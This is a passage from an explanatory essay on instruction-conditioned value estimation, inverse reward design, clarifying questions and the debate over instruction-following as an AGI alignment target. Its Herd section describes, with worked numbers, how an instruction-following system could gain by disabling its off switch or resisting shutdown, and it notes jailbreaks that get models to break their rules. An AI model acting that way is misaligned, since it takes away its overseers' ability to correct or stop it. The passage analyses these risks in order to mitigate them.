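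Suppose a patch has a plain red mushroom and two blue ones, and blue mushrooms are poisonous. The guide says "take the plain red one" because it is the only safe choice. A listener who assumes a long horizon thinks the guide would name this mushroom only if it were among the best anywhere, and so overestimates the value of red mushrooms. In the next patch, that listener may take a red mushroom over a better green one. A literal listener with no matching instruction picks at random and gets the green one a third of the time.

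The table above does not show this effect, since the listener who assumed four patches still beat the literal one. This may be because only about a third of the tourists in the experiment had a single patch to visit, whereas every speaker in the simulation had a horizon of 1.

Both papers address this by inferring the speaker's horizon along with the reward. Speakers with short horizons tend to give instructions and those with long horizons tend to give descriptions, so the form of the advice indicates how widely to apply it. The inferences are more cautious, but they avoid the loss from assuming the wrong horizon.

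Language-conditioned value functions mostly handle the short-horizon case. The reward is typically 1 when the agent has fulfilled the instruction, but an agent cannot fulfil a description such as "blue mushrooms are poisonous". A description has to change the rewards for other tasks, possibly for as long as the agent works for the person who gave it.

### Inverse reward design

Even a hand-written reward function may capture only part of what the engineer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward function does not cover, and drives through it because that route is shorter.

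Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward, r̃, as evidence about the true one, r. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind, M:

P(r̃ | r, M) ∝ exp(β × the true return, under r, of the behaviour that r̃ produces in M)

P(r | r̃, M) ∝ P(r̃ | r, M) P(r)

M contains no lava, so Alice would be equally likely to write the reward she did whether her true reward penalises lava or ignores it. The robot should therefore remain uncertain about the true reward for lava, even though the written reward assigns it a definite number.

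A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it. Suppose the shortcut saves 2 points, and lava is worth either +10 or −10, with equal probability. The shortcut is then worth +2 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning, which gives more weight to the bad case. In their simulated worlds, this kept the robot away from lava. But such a robot may also avoid a harmless surface that the designer never tested, such as a new carpet.

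*Inverse Reward Design* compares reward design to language, with the designer as the speaker, the written reward as the sentence, and the test environment as the context. Sumers and colleagues show that, when the horizon is known, their pragmatic listener performs the same inference on a sentence. The main difference is that a speaker can refer to things that are not present, so a guide can warn about a poisonous mushroom that is in no visible patch. Both methods can weigh only the rewards they are set up to include. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists the requirements as a prior over true rewards and a feasible way to approximate the posterior.

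### What a question is worth

Uncertainty about an instruction changes what "value" means. Suppose a person says "bring me my mug", and there are two mugs, one blue and one white, each equally likely to be the right one. The robot can bring either mug, or it can bring both, which takes longer.

| Action | If the blue mug is right | If the white mug is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the blue mug | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
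| Bring the white mug | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bring both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The optimal value is 1 under either reading, so the average of the two optimal values is also 1. But no single action is worth more than 0.6 on average, because the robot has to act without knowing which reading is right. In general, for the same reason,

E[maxₐ Q(s, a, r)] ≥ maxₐ E[Q(s, a, r)].

The gap of 0.4 is what a clarifying question is worth if the answer is certain to be correct. The robot should ask if the cost to the person of being interrupted is below 0.4. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the general rule for a question q as

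VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b),

where b is the agent's belief about what the person wants, b_y is its belief after the answer y, and V is the expected value of the best action for a given belief. The agent asks the question with the largest VoI minus cost, or acts if no question is worth its cost.

If the answer is right only 80% of the time, perhaps because the robot mishears, the best action afterwards is worth 0.8 and the question is worth 0.2. At 60%, the question is worth nothing, because the robot could still do no better than bring both mugs. The answer would reduce its uncertainty but would not lead to a better action. The question is also worth more when the stakes are higher. If every value in the table were ten times as large, a question whose answer is always right would be worth 4.

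This is why Dong and colleagues object to the common method of asking whenever confidence falls below a threshold. They compared their rule with such methods on guessing games, medical diagnosis, online shopping and flight choices derived from Lin and colleagues' data. Without any tuning, their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

To decide whether to ask what an instruction means, an agent needs a separate value for each reading, not just a single number from V(s, l) or Q(s, a, l). A network trained on a mixture of both readings could learn the right-hand column of the table and correctly choose to bring both mugs. But it would also return 0.6 for a clear instruction that takes a while to carry out, where a question would be useless. Predicting the whole distribution of returns does not solve this, because an equal chance of success or failure could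 come from either an unclear instruction or a slippery mug, and a question helps only with the first.

### Asking first or correcting afterwards

The robot could also bring one mug and see whether the person objects. If the guess is wrong, the person corrects it and the robot brings the right mug. Suppose the wait and the trouble of correcting the robot reduce the reward by k. Guessing is then worth 0.5 + 0.5(1 − k) = 1 − k/2. Asking reduces the reward by c, so it is worth 1 − c. Asking is better only if c is less than half of k. With k = 0.1, c has to be less than 0.05. If the robot could make only one attempt, k would be 1 and guessing would be worth 0.5.

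In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) include such corrections in REVOIR, a method for language models. They describe the situation as an assistance game, in which a person and an agent share a reward function that only the person knows. REVOIR generates several guesses about what the person wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the person's replies to possible questions and actions, and chooses the question or action with the highest expected value.

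On household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of people's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% while asking roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did better than a version that always asked. On ambiguous factual questions where users could easily correct the answer, it often determined that asking first had no benefit. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt this way, and asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

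Language models simulated the users in these tests, and a language model also supplied REVOIR's probabilities and rewards. If that model doesn't generate the right reading, the calculation cannot include it. If it assigns probability 1 to a wrong reading, every question has a calculated value of zero. *CLEAT* (2026) instead learns a value model for clarification from task outcomes, so its estimates are based more closely on what questions actually achieve.

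### Instruction-following as an alignment target

The systems above follow instructions in narrow settings. Some AI safety researchers ask whether following instructions could be the main aim of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason and learn about any topic. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Seth Herd (2025) compares two reasons a developer might give for expecting its first AGI to be safe: that it follows instructions, or that it has learned human values. Herd considers instruction-following both easier to achieve and more likely to be what developers attempt.

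The argument for building AGI to follow instructions has four parts. Developers already train models this way, so it is the default if AGI arrives soon. It keeps the people who build the system in control. It makes the system somewhat corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or shut it down, so they don't have to get everything right at the first attempt. And they can instruct the system to be honest about its intentions and to help with the remaining alignment work. They can also tell it to "do what I mean and check", in which case it would predict the likely results of a major request and confirm them before acting.

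After considering several problems, Herd became less confident that this target would be easy, but still prefers it to value alignment for a first AGI. Herd opposes building AGI now.

A system trained to fulfil its latest instruction has an incentive to prevent anyone from changing that instruction. This is because the formal setting for language-conditioned values keeps the instruction l fixed throughout an episode, so the value for "fetch the coffee" counts only whether the coffee is fetched. Suppose this value is 0.8 if nobody interferes, and there is a 10% chance that someone will cancel the errand. Disabling the off switch then raises the value from 0.72 to 0.8.

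As a remedy, Herd proposes making the system care most about following whatever instruction comes next. But this gives the system a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot follow further instructions once it has shut down. Herd therefore suggests ranking its goals so that it first shuts down if told to, then remains open to new instructions, then carries out the current one. Herd admits that this feels like "a clumsy hack", but notes that current language models can already rank several goals fairly well.

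It is also unclear whose instructions should count. The system has to recognise its principals (the people entitled to instruct it), resist impostors, and handle cases where principals disagree or one of them dies. Users regularly get language models to break their rules with cleverly written prompts, called jailbreaks. Training a system more strongly to follow instructions could make it more likely to obey such prompts.

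A system that follows its principals perfectly can still do great harm if they are foolish or malicious, and the danger grows as more people gain control of such systems. Herd expects that whoever attacked first would have the advantage, and thinks only government control could realistically limit their spread.

Developers train models to follow instructions, but also to predict text, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems. A system with a memory can reflect on how these aims fit together and keep its conclusions, and Herd argues that the result is hard to predict.

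### Objections and replies

A commenter on Herd's post raised another objection, that perfect instruction-following may be the same as value alignment. People want a system to do what they mean, and what they mean depends on their values, so a system that always did what they meant would have to know those values and act on them.

Herd agreed about the perfect case but replied that instruction-following tolerates mistakes better, because the principal can explain further and the system can ask. The mug example supports this reply, since the robot needs to know only which mug the person means, and can find out by asking, without a complete account of the person's values. But this works only if the system recognises that it is uncertain. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models ask less as they reason more, which suggests that we can't assume it will.

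Another commenter doubted that there is always a single right answer. Someone who keeps trying and failing to quit smoking may regard either the wish to quit or the desire for a cigarette as a mistake. Different interpretations of the person's values then call for different actions. This is a problem for all the inference methods above, because they use Bayes' rule in a way that assumes one fixed reward function behind the person's words. Asking the smoker may not settle the matter, because the answer might differ between morning and night.

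The commenters also considered how much initiative the system should take. A system that took as much initiative as possible might respond to a request for coffee by rearranging the person's life so that they sleep better and no longer want any. Most people would not mean this when they ask for coffee, even though it could serve their deeper interests.

Another objection was that following instructions does not resolve conflicts between people. The commenter argued that training a model to refuse harmful requests gives it something like a reflex, and that as systems become more capable, no list of forbidden actions will cover all the ways one person's request can harm others. The system would have to weigh those harms, which requires a good grasp of human values. Herd accepted that developers might train systems both to follow instructions and to act on human values, but had assumed that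 they would give instructions priority to keep the system open to correction.

The sharpest criticism was that Herd relies too much on the flaws of current models and ignores the main difficulty, getting a trained system to have the intended aim at all. Herd conceded that a more coherent and self-aware AGI might resist jailbreaks, and replied that the post deliberately leaves that general difficulty to other work. Herd's case for instruction-following therefore compares what would happen if developers succeeded in making instructions the system's strongest aim with what would happen if they succeeded in doing the same with human values.

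### Aims and estimates

A learned value function returns a number for any sentence it receives, whether the sentence comes from the owner or an intruder. Other parts of the system determine which sentence it receives, whether a new one replaces it, and whether the agent acts to raise the number. So the value function does not supply the aim that people in this debate take for granted.

In SeeQ, for example, if a person changes the instruction, the Q-function scores the next proposed movements against the new instruction. The coffee problem does not arise as long as none of the eight proposed movements affects who can change the instruction. It could arise if the same kind of function guided an agent that can plan far ahead and take actions such as locking a door or changing a password.

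Conversely, a system that firmly aims to follow instructions may still have inaccurate estimates. It could mistake a closed drawer for an open one, or misread "my mug" without noticing that it was ambiguous. An accurate value function is also useful to systems with other aims, including a reward-seeking system whose grader happens to reward carrying out the instruction. SeeQ's success with groceries is evidence that its estimates are useful for packing groceries, but not that a more capable system would accept the instruction "stop".
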